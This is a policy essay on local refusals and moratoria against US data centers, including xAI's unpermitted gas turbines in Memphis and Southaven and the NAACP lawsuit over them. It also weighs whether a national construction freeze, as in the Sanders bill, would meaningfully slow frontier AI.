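Microsoft may have moved a data center project from one Wisconsin village to the next after local opposition. In October 2025 it dropped a plan for Caledonia after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. A few months later, neighboring Mount Pleasant approved 15 more Microsoft data center buildings. Microsoft was already building there and may have planned the expansion anyway, so it is unclear how much of the Caledonia project moved.

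To measure relocation properly, researchers would have to match each canceled project to later projects for the same customer. This is difficult because developers often propose sites under code names, such as Project Sail and Project West in Georgia, and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Michigan legislators have introduced a bill to ban such agreements. Even if this information were public, when a company had always planned five sites and lost one, there might be no particular project that replaced it.

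A rough calculation suggests that a developer can usually build elsewhere. Heatmap estimates that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, a developer who tried three places would succeed in at least one 88% of the time, despite opposition in all three. The real chance is lower where opponents learn from each other. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii, and one petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000 signatures. But many places still welcome data centers, and some states have taken away local governments' power to refuse them.

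### The reasons people give

According to Data Center Watch, the statewide and national groups that have joined local opponents focus on energy, water, land use and electricity bills. Trapnell reports that voters in the November measures mentioned most of the same concerns, along with noise and pressure on the local grid. TechRadar adds air pollution and doubts about the promised economic benefits. These doubts have some basis, since a very large data center may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers.

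Bommarito found that officials most often cite a gap in the zoning code as the reason for a moratorium, because a data center is not quite a warehouse, an office or a factory. About 40% of the moratorium texts document such a gap.

None of these accounts mentions the danger of AI itself. As far as the main trackers and Bommarito's survey show, no one has published a count of refusals that cite it, but the share is probably close to zero. Some residents and commissioners may still have it in mind, but a local government has to tie a land-use decision to health, safety or welfare in its own area, which is much easier to do with water use than with the behavior of a future model. Vermont's legislators had a similar reason to avoid talking about nuclear safety.

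The opponents' stated reasons determine what would satisfy them. Beale dealt with much of the objection to Project Blue by changing its cooling system. A developer that pays for its own power lines and quiets its fans has addressed most of the complaints on these lists, but those changes don't limit which models its customer can train there.

### How much capacity the refusals cover

The 25 data center cancellations that Heatmap counted in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecasts that US data centers will need 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The canceled projects equal only about 4% of that forecast.

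The 2026 figures are much larger. Saline Township's project costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, and a campus proposed for Troup County, Georgia, about $16 billion. At those prices, the $260 billion of cancellations reported by Heatmap would be about 16 to 22 gigawatts, or 15% to 21% of the 2035 forecast. The conversion is crude because some announced prices probably include servers and others don't.

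Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists 3,146 US projects worth about $3 trillion that are due to start between 2026 and 2030, an average of about 157 projects and $150 billion a quarter. Relae's 16 cancellations in the third quarter equal about 10% of that average by number but 43% by value, because opponents mostly stop very large projects. Heatmap's $130 billion equals 87% of the average value.

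Cancellations are not good evidence that local opposition is stopping most of the buildout, because developers propose far more than they build and often seek land and power in several places when they need only one. Most cancellations also come early, before a company has spent much. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts of capacity due to open that year showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition, and expected 30% to 50% of the projects to be late (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026).

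Shortages of power and equipment reduce the effect of a local refusal. If the country can make only so many transformers and gas turbines in a year, a county that turns away a data center frees its equipment for another one, and total computing capacity hardly changes. A refusal slows AI more if approved sites are the main constraint. That may be starting to happen in places where many counties refuse at once, but the national evidence so far suggests that power and equipment are the main constraints.

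The vetoes have not visibly slowed AI yet. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported in October 2026 that construction was still growing quickly despite the cancellations and moratoria. The largest companies raised their 2026 spending plans by at least $80 billion between January and October, while Heatmap was recording its $260 billion of canceled projects. Without the refusals, the companies might have built faster or more cheaply.

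A slowdown could still come later. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build once its developer has land, permits and power, so a campus that a county refused in the summer of 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028. The capacity companies use now was approved before most of these moratoria existed.

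## Data centers approved quickly

Some data centers have met almost no vetoes. In March 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, chose an empty appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, and by that summer it was running a supercomputer there called Colossus. xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months.

The factory was already on industrial land, so xAI didn't need a rezoning vote. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of permits and court filings, city council members said at several meetings that they had learned of the project from the press.

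Electricity was harder to get than land. The city's utility could deliver 50 megawatts by August 2024, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies the region's power, approved another 150 that November. The shortage of grid power mostly led xAI to burn gas in the city. It began installing gas turbines in June 2024, and by April 2025 it had 35, able to produce about 420 megawatts.

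### The turbines in Memphis

The Shelby County Health Department issues Clean Air Act construction permits in Memphis, but for a year it did not require xAI to get one for its turbines. It classed them as "nonroad engines", a category for movable machinery, because they were temporary. A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long advised that turbines at a site for fewer than 364 days did not need operating permits.

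The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, asked the department to act in August 2024 and again in April 2025. In spring 2025, Memphis's mayor said only 15 of the turbines were running, but the center published thermal images that showed heat coming from 33.

On July 2, 2025, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, which could emit about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form smog, and Memphis's air already violated the federal ozone standard. Opponents estimated that the 35 turbines could have emitted 1,000 to 2,100 tons a year, five to ten times as much per turbine as the permitted ones. The permit seems to have been useful, but it came more than a year after the first turbines.

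The NAACP and a local group appealed to the county's air pollution board. In December 2025 the board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, because xAI said it had removed the turbines that lacked permits. The board never decided whether the exemption had been lawful, and by then xAI was relying on a similar one in Mississippi.

### Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from the first site. According to state correspondence cited in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI vice president emailed Mississippi's environmental agency on July 25 about using gas turbines there. The agency replied four days later that the turbines would need no permit if they sat on trailers and stayed less than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

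These turbines power Colossus 2, a second data center just across the state line in Memphis. Tennessee officials had no authority over the power plant, and Mississippi officials had none over the data center, although the pollution reaches people in both states.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven without an air permit | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Mississippi had just granted the exemption |
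| October 2025 | 18 | |
| January 2026 | 27 | EPA rejected the "nonroad engine" argument |
| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP asked a judge to stop the turbines |
| July 2026 | 69 | Mississippi set dates for removing them |

In January 2026 EPA issued a rule explaining that large turbines used long-term at one site are stationary even if they are portable, so they need permits. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported that thermal images showed the Southaven turbines still running afterward. EPA did not order xAI to stop.

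Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines in March. It met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven, according to the NAACP (2026). xAI kept adding temporary turbines, which the permit did not cover, without giving the state prior notice. In May, state regulators told reporters that xAI didn't have to notify them. Asked whether there was any limit on the number, they said they were "evaluating the situation", according to Rozier's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

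On July 30 the agency and xAI agreed on a schedule for removing all the temporary turbines by July 2027. The schedule let 13 of them stay past 12 months because the permanent turbines were late. The state was waiving its own condition, since the exemption had depended on the 12-month limit.

### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't act. The NAACP sued in April 2026, asking the court to shut down the turbines until xAI had permits and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It then asked for an order stopping the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled a hearing on that request for August 24 but postponed it, according to Webull.

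In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department argued that the executive branch decides when to enforce federal law, so a private group cannot continue the case over the executive's objection. It also argued that a shutdown would harm national security. A Pentagon official stated that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only three suited to critical work on classified networks and had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the motion in July, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

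Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but not end it. The federal appeals court had already refused to pause the proceedings, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a release from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. Days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, again seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

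On October 30, 15 months after the first turbines arrived, Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown found the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI they were exempt, but held that the state's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided on fines or a shutdown.

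The Mississippi permit board has since reaffirmed its approval of the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Musk also announced two more data centers for the site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

### Why nobody stopped the turbines in time

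At least three bodies could have stopped the Southaven turbines. Mississippi's agency could have required a permit before the first turbine arrived. EPA could have overruled the state, because the Clean Air Act lets it issue orders or go to court to prevent construction that breaks the permit rules. A federal judge could have ordered a shutdown. In the earlier example, at least one of three independent officials stops a dangerous facility 97% of the time.

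These three were not independent. The county and the state both relied on the idea that temporary turbines don't count, which matched EPA's old regional advice, so their decisions rested mostly on one judgment. EPA changed its position in January 2026 but didn't enforce the new one. The judge was the only one of the three with no stake in the earlier advice, but she could act only after someone sued, and the Justice Department's intervention gave her more to decide before she could consider a shutdown.

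The exemption also meant that no regulator had to make a decision before the turbines ran. A slow regulator delays a company that needs a permit, but once the state had told xAI that it needed none, xAI could keep running turbines through any delay by a regulator or a court. Requiring a permit would probably have delayed xAI by about half a year, judging by the one in Memphis, which it applied for in January 2025.

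Fines are unlikely to discourage a company of this size. The maximum fine for one continuous violation from August 2025 to early December 2026 would be about $61 million. SpaceX would spend that much on capital projects roughly every six hours at the upper end of its 2026 plans. Even if the judge counted several violations, releasing a frontier model early could easily be worth more to xAI than the fine. A shutdown order would be a much stronger deterrent.

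### What the regulators had to gain

Mississippi's government wanted the project. Governor Tate Reeves wrote in support of xAI in the lawsuit, citing its $20 billion investment in the state and thousands of jobs (Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*). The federal government had ties to the company. The military uses Grok, and Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and then ran the administration's cost-cutting initiative for several months.

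These interests could explain the leniency without any secret deal. They are weaker evidence of regulatory capture than the emails between Pacific Gas & Electric and California's utility commission, because the politicians openly wanted the project and the environmental staff may have sincerely believed their reading of the rules.

Regulators' treatment of xAI was also mixed. EPA's January rule went against xAI's interests, though the same administration later defended the company. Mississippi's agency has accused xAI of starting construction without the required water permits, and xAI could face $6.1 million in fines, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). The company is cooperating with the state to resolve this (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026).

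Mississippi argues that the decision on air permits was its own to make and that the NAACP's suit threatens its ability to regulate the state's environment (Hardiman, *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*). It has a point, because a company that asks the regulator for guidance and follows it should usually be able to rely on it. xAI can fairly use that argument against a large fine, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the turbines running once a judge has found that the guidance was wrong.

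xAI also says that it is removing the temporary turbines quickly, fitting them with new pollution controls and building sound walls. Some of the turbines already had controls for nitrogen oxides, so actual emissions may be well below the maximum that the NAACP's lawyers cite. Nobody outside the company can be sure, because a permit would have required the testing and monitoring that would settle it.

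### States that overrule their counties

Regulators in Memphis and Southaven asked little of the developer. In 2025, West Virginia passed a law to reduce the number of regulators developers face. It bars local limits on data centers and leaves the decisions to state officials.

According to The Regulatory Review, the legislature cited the threat of cyberattacks as well as competition with China. Competition is a reason to build quickly, but using it to justify overriding local review assumes that review causes much of the delay. Cyberattacks are an odd reason to override zoning, since a county's limits on noise or building height don't make a server easier to hack. The legislature could have addressed cyberattacks by requiring data centers to meet a security standard.

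The law also gives the host county only about 30% of the property tax from these projects, and the state directs most of the rest elsewhere. Counties therefore have less reason to weaken their reviews to attract a project. But they no longer have a say in approvals, and the state officials who decide answer to a government that keeps more of the money.

The first test was in Tucker County, where Fundamental Data wanted to build a gas plant for a data center near the small towns of Davis and Thomas. The company blacked out much of its permit application as confidential business information, so residents could not check the pollution estimates in any detail. The state's environmental agency approved the air permit in August 2025. Outside scrutiny matters more when there is only one approver, and this application received very little.

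Local governments can also approve large projects quickly on their own. In the spring of 2026, the three-member county commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a data center development on 40,000 acres, more than twice the size of Manhattan. The commissioners did so despite protests, citing economic and national security benefits. A county of about 60,000 people was in effect judging whether a project helps national security, though it has no particular expertise on that question and no one else in that vote was checking its judgment.

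Other states may not follow West Virginia. Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that state governments have successfully overridden local limits on housing, because state politicians usually favor growth more than local ones do. He thinks data centers are now too unpopular for the same approach to work, and governors who once courted them, such as Greg Abbott of Texas, have started to restrict them. He sees more support in Washington, where officials worry about losing an AI race.

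### Federal permits, federal land and the grid

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews, find federal land for data centers and consider standing permits for routine work.

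Agencies have carried out parts of it. The Army Corps of Engineers, which regulates building in wetlands, named data centers in a standing permit for commercial projects that fill up to half an acre, effective in March 2026. In September 2025 EPA said it would let developers build the parts of a project that emit no pollution before they have an air permit. Building early saves time but makes the permit harder to refuse. A regulator who turns down the turbines after the building is up faces some of the same pressure New York did at the Shoreham nuclear plant, where a late refusal wasted billions of dollars.

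The order does not change county zoning. In March 2026 the White House asked for less stringent permitting in a proposed federal framework for AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Framework Would Ease Data Center Permitting* (2026), but the framework has no legal force until Congress acts on it.

Building on federal land avoids most local vetoes, because counties generally can't apply their zoning to federal property. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers, and it began inviting proposals from developers that year. The Air Force offered land at five bases. These projects still need electricity and usually state air permits, so the states keep some influence over them.

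Many data centers wait longest for a grid connection, and the federal government has tried to speed that up too. Utilities and state regulators have traditionally decided how large customers connect. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts, and asked it to finish by April 30, 2026. His proposal would speed up connections for data centers that agree to cut their power use when supplies are short or that bring their own power plants. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, to write rules for data centers that connect beside a power plant.

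State regulators objected that Wright's proposal intruded on their authority, since the Federal Power Act leaves retail electricity sales to the states. A national rule would take away a state veto that has been quite effective. The rule would have little effect on the pause in Texas, though, because FERC has almost no authority over that state's main grid.

### Bills to strengthen local governments

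By contrast, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House introduced the Data Center Community Empowerment Act on November 18, 2026, which would give local governments independent technical experts supported by the Department of Energy. Many local governments lack the expertise to assess a project or negotiate with a developer, according to Congressman Sam Liccardo's office (*New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development*, 2026).

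The bill would make small boards less dependent on developers for technical facts, but it would not give counties any new power to refuse a project. The department is also offering its own land for data centers, so local officials would have some reason to ask how independent its experts are.

A week earlier, Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon had introduced a bill to ban data centers on land managed by the Forest Service or the Interior Department. Land the government sells would return to public ownership if a buyer used it for a data center without Congress's approval, according to DataCenterFeed's *Dexter Bill Would Ban Data Center Construction* (2026). The ban would not cover the Energy Department's four sites or the Air Force bases, where the government's plans are furthest along.

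An older bill, proposed in June by Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, would bar developers from suing a local government in federal court for refusing a data center on documented grounds such as water or public health. It would also bar federal agencies from approving permits for a developer that is suing over a refusal in any court (Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026)).

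The second provision would matter more. The suit that led Saline Township, Michigan, to settle was based on state law, so a bar on federal lawsuits might not have helped the township. Losing federal permits would hurt only developers that need them, but a developer that needs one to fill a wetland might hesitate to sue.

The AI Now Institute wants Congress to go further and declare that the president cannot use emergency powers to override state and local rules on data centers (AI Now Institute, *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*). None of these three bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

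### Iver, England

Britain has a more complete form of one-stop approval. When an English council refuses a project, the developer can appeal to the national government, and a minister can take over the decision. Buckinghamshire Council refused a large data center on protected land beside the M25 motorway at Iver, west of London. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved it.

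Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the permission in court. The government had decided that the project did not need a full environmental impact assessment, partly because the developer would take steps to limit the harm. But the permission did not require all of those steps. In January 2026 the government conceded that this was a serious error and that the court should cancel the permission.

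A minister who wanted more data centers made this basic mistake while overruling a council that had refused. The concession was about the procedure, so it does not show that the council was right. After a court cancels a permission like this one, the minister decides again and can approve the same project with better conditions.

The correction was quicker and less disruptive than the one in Mississippi. It took about six months, and no one was yet running a data center on the site. The British minister had to publish reasons for the decision, which the campaigners' lawyers could compare with the conditions. Mississippi granted its exemption in a short letter to xAI, and outsiders had no chance to comment before the turbines arrived. A fast central decision is easier to correct if the approver has to explain it publicly before the developer can build.

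### Trading speed for security

The officials who granted the fast approvals described so far asked nothing about the AI that the data centers would run. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed using faster approval to change that. In its "special compute zones," the federal government would help companies build very large AI data centers quickly by speeding up environmental reviews and helping them get power. In return, the companies would have to meet strict security standards, mainly to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights.

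This would let the government make its demands when a company most wants something from it. A county has the same opportunity but can't judge whether a company's defenses would stop a foreign intelligence agency. But preventing theft is only part of safety, because a company can still train a dangerous model in a well-guarded data center and then release it.

President Biden adopted something close to the idea in January 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14141 and directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for frontier AI data centers. Developers would have to meet security standards and agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models they built or ran there. They would also have to meet conditions that had little to do with AI safety, such as obtaining enough new clean power to match their use.

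Trump revoked that order six months later, in the same July 2025 order that sped up permits. The administration kept the plan to offer federal land, but its order did not require anyone to evaluate the models. The United States had briefly offered fast approval in exchange for safety conditions, but ended the offer before any company had built a data center under those terms.

A future government could revive Biden's policy of attaching conditions to data centers on federal land, and local refusals might make that easier. Companies will accept such conditions only if the federal land is better than what they can get elsewhere. When most counties welcomed data centers, a developer could avoid Biden's terms by building on private land. If enough counties refuse, a federal site that no county can block becomes more valuable, and the government can ask for more in exchange.

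A lease could also let the government halt a data center's operations, which county zoning rarely allows. If a company broke its safety commitments, the government could end the lease, and the company could not quickly move billions of dollars' worth of servers. It is less certain that officials would use that power. In Southaven, the Justice Department argued against shutting down a power plant that lacked air permits because the military relied on the AI model the plant powered. A government that was both landlord and customer would have the same reason not to end a lease.

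## The dispute over blocking data centers to slow AI

Most refusals so far have been about noise, water and electricity bills, but some people want to block data centers because of the AI that runs in them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to stop construction nationwide. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether such a pause would help.

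### What the bill would stop

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either feeds at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The moratorium would block new construction and upgrades and halt those already under way. The federal government could then face the kind of lawsuits over lost property that Bommarito warns local officials about.

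The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met certain conditions. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, and workers would have to share in the gains from AI. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bills, harm the environment or take public subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities would also need the power to approve or reject each data center, including in states like West Virginia that have taken this power away from their counties.

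Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally, since every large building does some environmental harm. The conditions would bind Congress only politically, because a later Congress could end the moratorium by passing any law to that effect. The bill would mainly change the status quo. At present, anyone who wants a federal AI law has to get it past the House, 60 senators and the president, while companies can build in the meantime. Under a moratorium, the companies would need a new law before they could build. But 41 senators could also keep the ban in place after most of Congress thought it had done its job.

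Sanders was the Senate version's only sponsor, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists its referral to the Commerce Committee in March as the latest action. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has also called for a moratorium and urged his party to act before it loses its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

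Democratic leaders have not joined them. In July, Senate leader Chuck Schumer said that Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, endorsed a moratorium in June. A month later he said he would first try rules on pollution, siting and electricity rates, and keep the moratorium as a fallback. The current bills lapse in early January. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to introduce a similar bill in the new Congress but is unsure how far it will get (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

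### Computing power and buildings

The argument for blocking data centers starts from a premise that both sides accept, that frontier AI depends on them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, describes the sites that train and run frontier models as warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities. Koopman and Frazier, who oppose the moratorium, write in *The problem with pausing data centers*, "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses slowing AI in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks the field's dependence on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain gives significant leverage to anyone trying to slow it.

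Buildings are a cruder way to use that leverage than chips, because local refusals don't stop existing data centers from running. Their owners can still move chips from other services to AI, and their researchers can find algorithms that get more out of each chip. Local refusals also don't stop a company from converting an old building, as xAI did with the appliance factory in Memphis.

The Sanders bill would do more than ban construction, because it also bars upgrades to existing sites and counts server racks as part of a data center. If courts decided that replacing old chips with new ones is an upgrade, the country's AI hardware would stay roughly as it is now, which is far harsher than a construction ban. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it is hard to know which of the two Congress would be voting for.

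### How much time a refusal gains

A refusal that forces a company to start again elsewhere can be expensive because of the delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the center's lifetime, or over 5% of its total value.

By the same estimate, a year's delay to the 1,383-megawatt project in Saline Township, Michigan, would cost nearly $7 billion, which indicates how much a company could offer to avoid a refusal. The developer settled with the township for promises worth about $14 million, roughly one five-hundredth of that. Some skeptics compare local bans to strict housing rules, which price out poor tenants but not rich ones. AI companies are like the rich tenants, because they can outbid almost anyone if land becomes scarce.

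The comparison works only while some places are still willing to sell. A statewide or national ban leaves no sellers in the area it covers, and money has so far done little to sway voters, who took the restrictive side in nearly all of the November ballot measures. A company refused by a single county can still try others, though nobody has measured how often companies do.

By a rough calculation, a one-year national freeze that held a leading company's hardware constant would delay it by about six months. Suppose the company's computing power normally doubles every year, and better algorithms also double what it gets from each chip, so its effective computing power grows fourfold. During the freeze, better algorithms alone would double its effective power, which it would otherwise have done in six months.

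If there is no freeze but local refusals remove a fifth of the new capacity, the company's hardware grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, and its effective power grows by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4. This delays the company by about four weeks, even if none of the refused projects moves elsewhere.

The growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on whether developing better algorithms also takes more computing power, since researchers find them partly by running many experiments. If progress on algorithms stopped along with construction, a one-year freeze would delay AI by a full year. Still, the four-week estimate suggests that a county zoning board would not slow frontier AI much on its own.

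### Spare computing power

If developers had to stop training larger models while factories kept making chips, someone could use all the accumulated chips at once when the pause ended and produce a much more capable model. Carlsmith lists this buildup, known as an overhang, as one danger because a society that had not been able to adapt gradually might cope badly with a sudden jump.

The objection is weaker against a ban on buildings than against a ban on training, because companies that had stockpiled chips would still have to build data centers when the ban ended before they could use them for training. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites take more than a few months but less than two years to go from empty land to operation, even at the speed of recent construction. Power equipment would probably also be in short supply when every company started building at once.

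In the earlier example, a company that lost a year of hardware growth and caught up completely in the next would see its effective power grow eightfold in that second year instead of fourfold. That is faster than anyone would have planned for, and testers and regulators would have less time to learn from each generation of models. But the company would be no further ahead than it would have been without the freeze. The overhang makes the pause less useful, but it does not make dangerous models arrive earlier unless the pause also lets a less careful company take the lead.

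### Whether anyone would use the time

Carlsmith argues that developers may fail to make powerful models safe if they don't have enough time for safety research at each stage. He thinks this time matters even if AI systems end up doing most of the research. He also points out that the harshest restraints, which shut down nearly all AI development, can prevent the very research that the pause was supposed to make possible. A shortage of computing power might have a similar effect, since companies would have to choose between safety experiments and products that earn money.

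Koopman and Frazier say that constraining computing power "doesn't buy time for safety" and only lets politicians ration progress. Local pauses show that governments sometimes use the time well when they have a specific task within their own authority. Mason, Michigan, has used its pause for zoning rules, and New York has used its pause for an environmental study. But a county can regulate land and noise, not what AI companies do with the extra months. Congress could write an AI law during a national pause, but nobody has tried this, and whether Congress would do so is a guess.

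Some people hope that a delay would leave the big decisions to a better-prepared government after the next president takes office in January 2029. A national moratorium would need either the signature of the current president, who wants faster construction, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Local refusals need neither, and those made in 2026 will reduce capacity mostly from 2028 onward, so the argument has some force. But it assumes that the next government will be more careful and that AI will not have become dangerous by then.

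### Rivals at home and abroad

A national freeze on new data centers would hold back the companies that build the most. Competitors some months behind could catch up using existing data centers, and some of them publish their model weights, which nobody can recall once they are out. A freeze could therefore make dangerous abilities more widely available while slowing the companies that governments can most easily watch.

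Foreign competition is the more common objection. *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warned that a freeze would "hand a strategic advantage to our global competitors". The US Senate bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI chips and servers to any country without laws comparable to those it would require at home. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China, and would make it much harder for American companies to move their projects overseas. But Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so to work, the ban would have to cover foreign-made hardware, as some existing American controls do. China's Huawei would still make its own chips.

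Carlsmith gives a simple example of two countries deciding whether to rush. If the first country builds superintelligent AI and its rival does not, the risk of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%.

Suppose each country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at v, and extinction at 0. It values the outcome in which neither rushes at (1 + v)/2, halfway between the first two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Holding back is better whenever v is more than about 0.11, so a country would prefer to rush only if it considered its rival's leadership almost as bad as extinction. If the rival rushes, however, holding back is worth only 0.4v, and rushing is better.

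The two countries can therefore both keep rushing or both keep holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In this example, a moratorium by one country makes sense if it helps persuade the rival to stop, but it makes things worse if the rival is going to rush anyway. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as open to slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too.

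A country with a lead has a third option, slowing down only for as long as the lead lasts. China has less computing power than the United States, a "compute gap" that Epoch AI covered in a November 2026 report. The gap gives the United States some room to slow down, but nobody can say with much confidence how many months it allows, because the two countries also differ in algorithms and in how they use their chips.

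### Local anger as a lever

Very few people can affect what an AI company trains, but many can attend a zoning hearing, so supporters of blocking data centers see local refusal as the one means of influence ordinary people already have. It seems to sway politicians. Pallone told Siegel that he endorsed a moratorium after about half a dozen towns in his New Jersey district had paused or rejected data centers. Hawley's call for one followed heavy Republican losses. Edwards cites an analysis by his magazine, Newsweek, which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Data centers were not the only issue in those races, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

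Critics who are themselves worried about AI fear that fighting data centers will tie their cause to weak claims about water. Even where water is a real problem, as in Tucson, a new cooling system can solve it without changing which AI models companies train. These critics also expect a bill from Sanders to make AI safety look like a left-wing cause, which would lead the right to resist later proposals to regulate AI models. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarization among the ways a badly executed slowdown could do harm.

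That has not happened yet. Every House member who introduced the bill is a Democrat, but opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, according to Newsweek. Cohen (2026) argues in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that the issue can bring rural and urban communities together. But she presents this as a way to broaden the Democratic coalition, and that kind of party advantage could eventually drive Republicans away.

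People can also work together without sharing a motive. A farmer who dislikes the noise and a researcher who fears losing control of AI can vote against the same rezoning. Some politicians have both kinds of concern. Hawley wants to protect electricity customers, and he also opened an investigation of OpenAI after a July incident and has pressed witnesses on who is liable when AI agents cause harm.

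The coalition is likely to come under strain when somebody offers a compromise. The rules Pallone wants to try first would deal with pollution, siting and electricity rates. Another bill, the GRID Act, which Hawley cosponsored, would keep new data centers of at least 20 megawatts off the grid, so more of them would probably build their own gas plants, as xAI did. None of these measures would limit which AI models anyone trains. Federal approval of AI products is the only condition in the Sanders bill that deals directly with dangerous models, and it is probably the easiest to drop, since most local opponents have never asked for it. The other members of the coalition will probably settle without those who joined because of AI risk.

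### Oversight instead of bans

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, is less hostile to local pauses than the industry is. Its *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to collect data, make companies more open and negotiate with residents. It also argues that slowing construction will not reduce the demand for computing power. But Brookings mostly recommends oversight of buildings. It wants more public information, agreements that benefit the host community, and protection for people's electricity bills. A data center could meet all of these standards and still be used to train a dangerous model.

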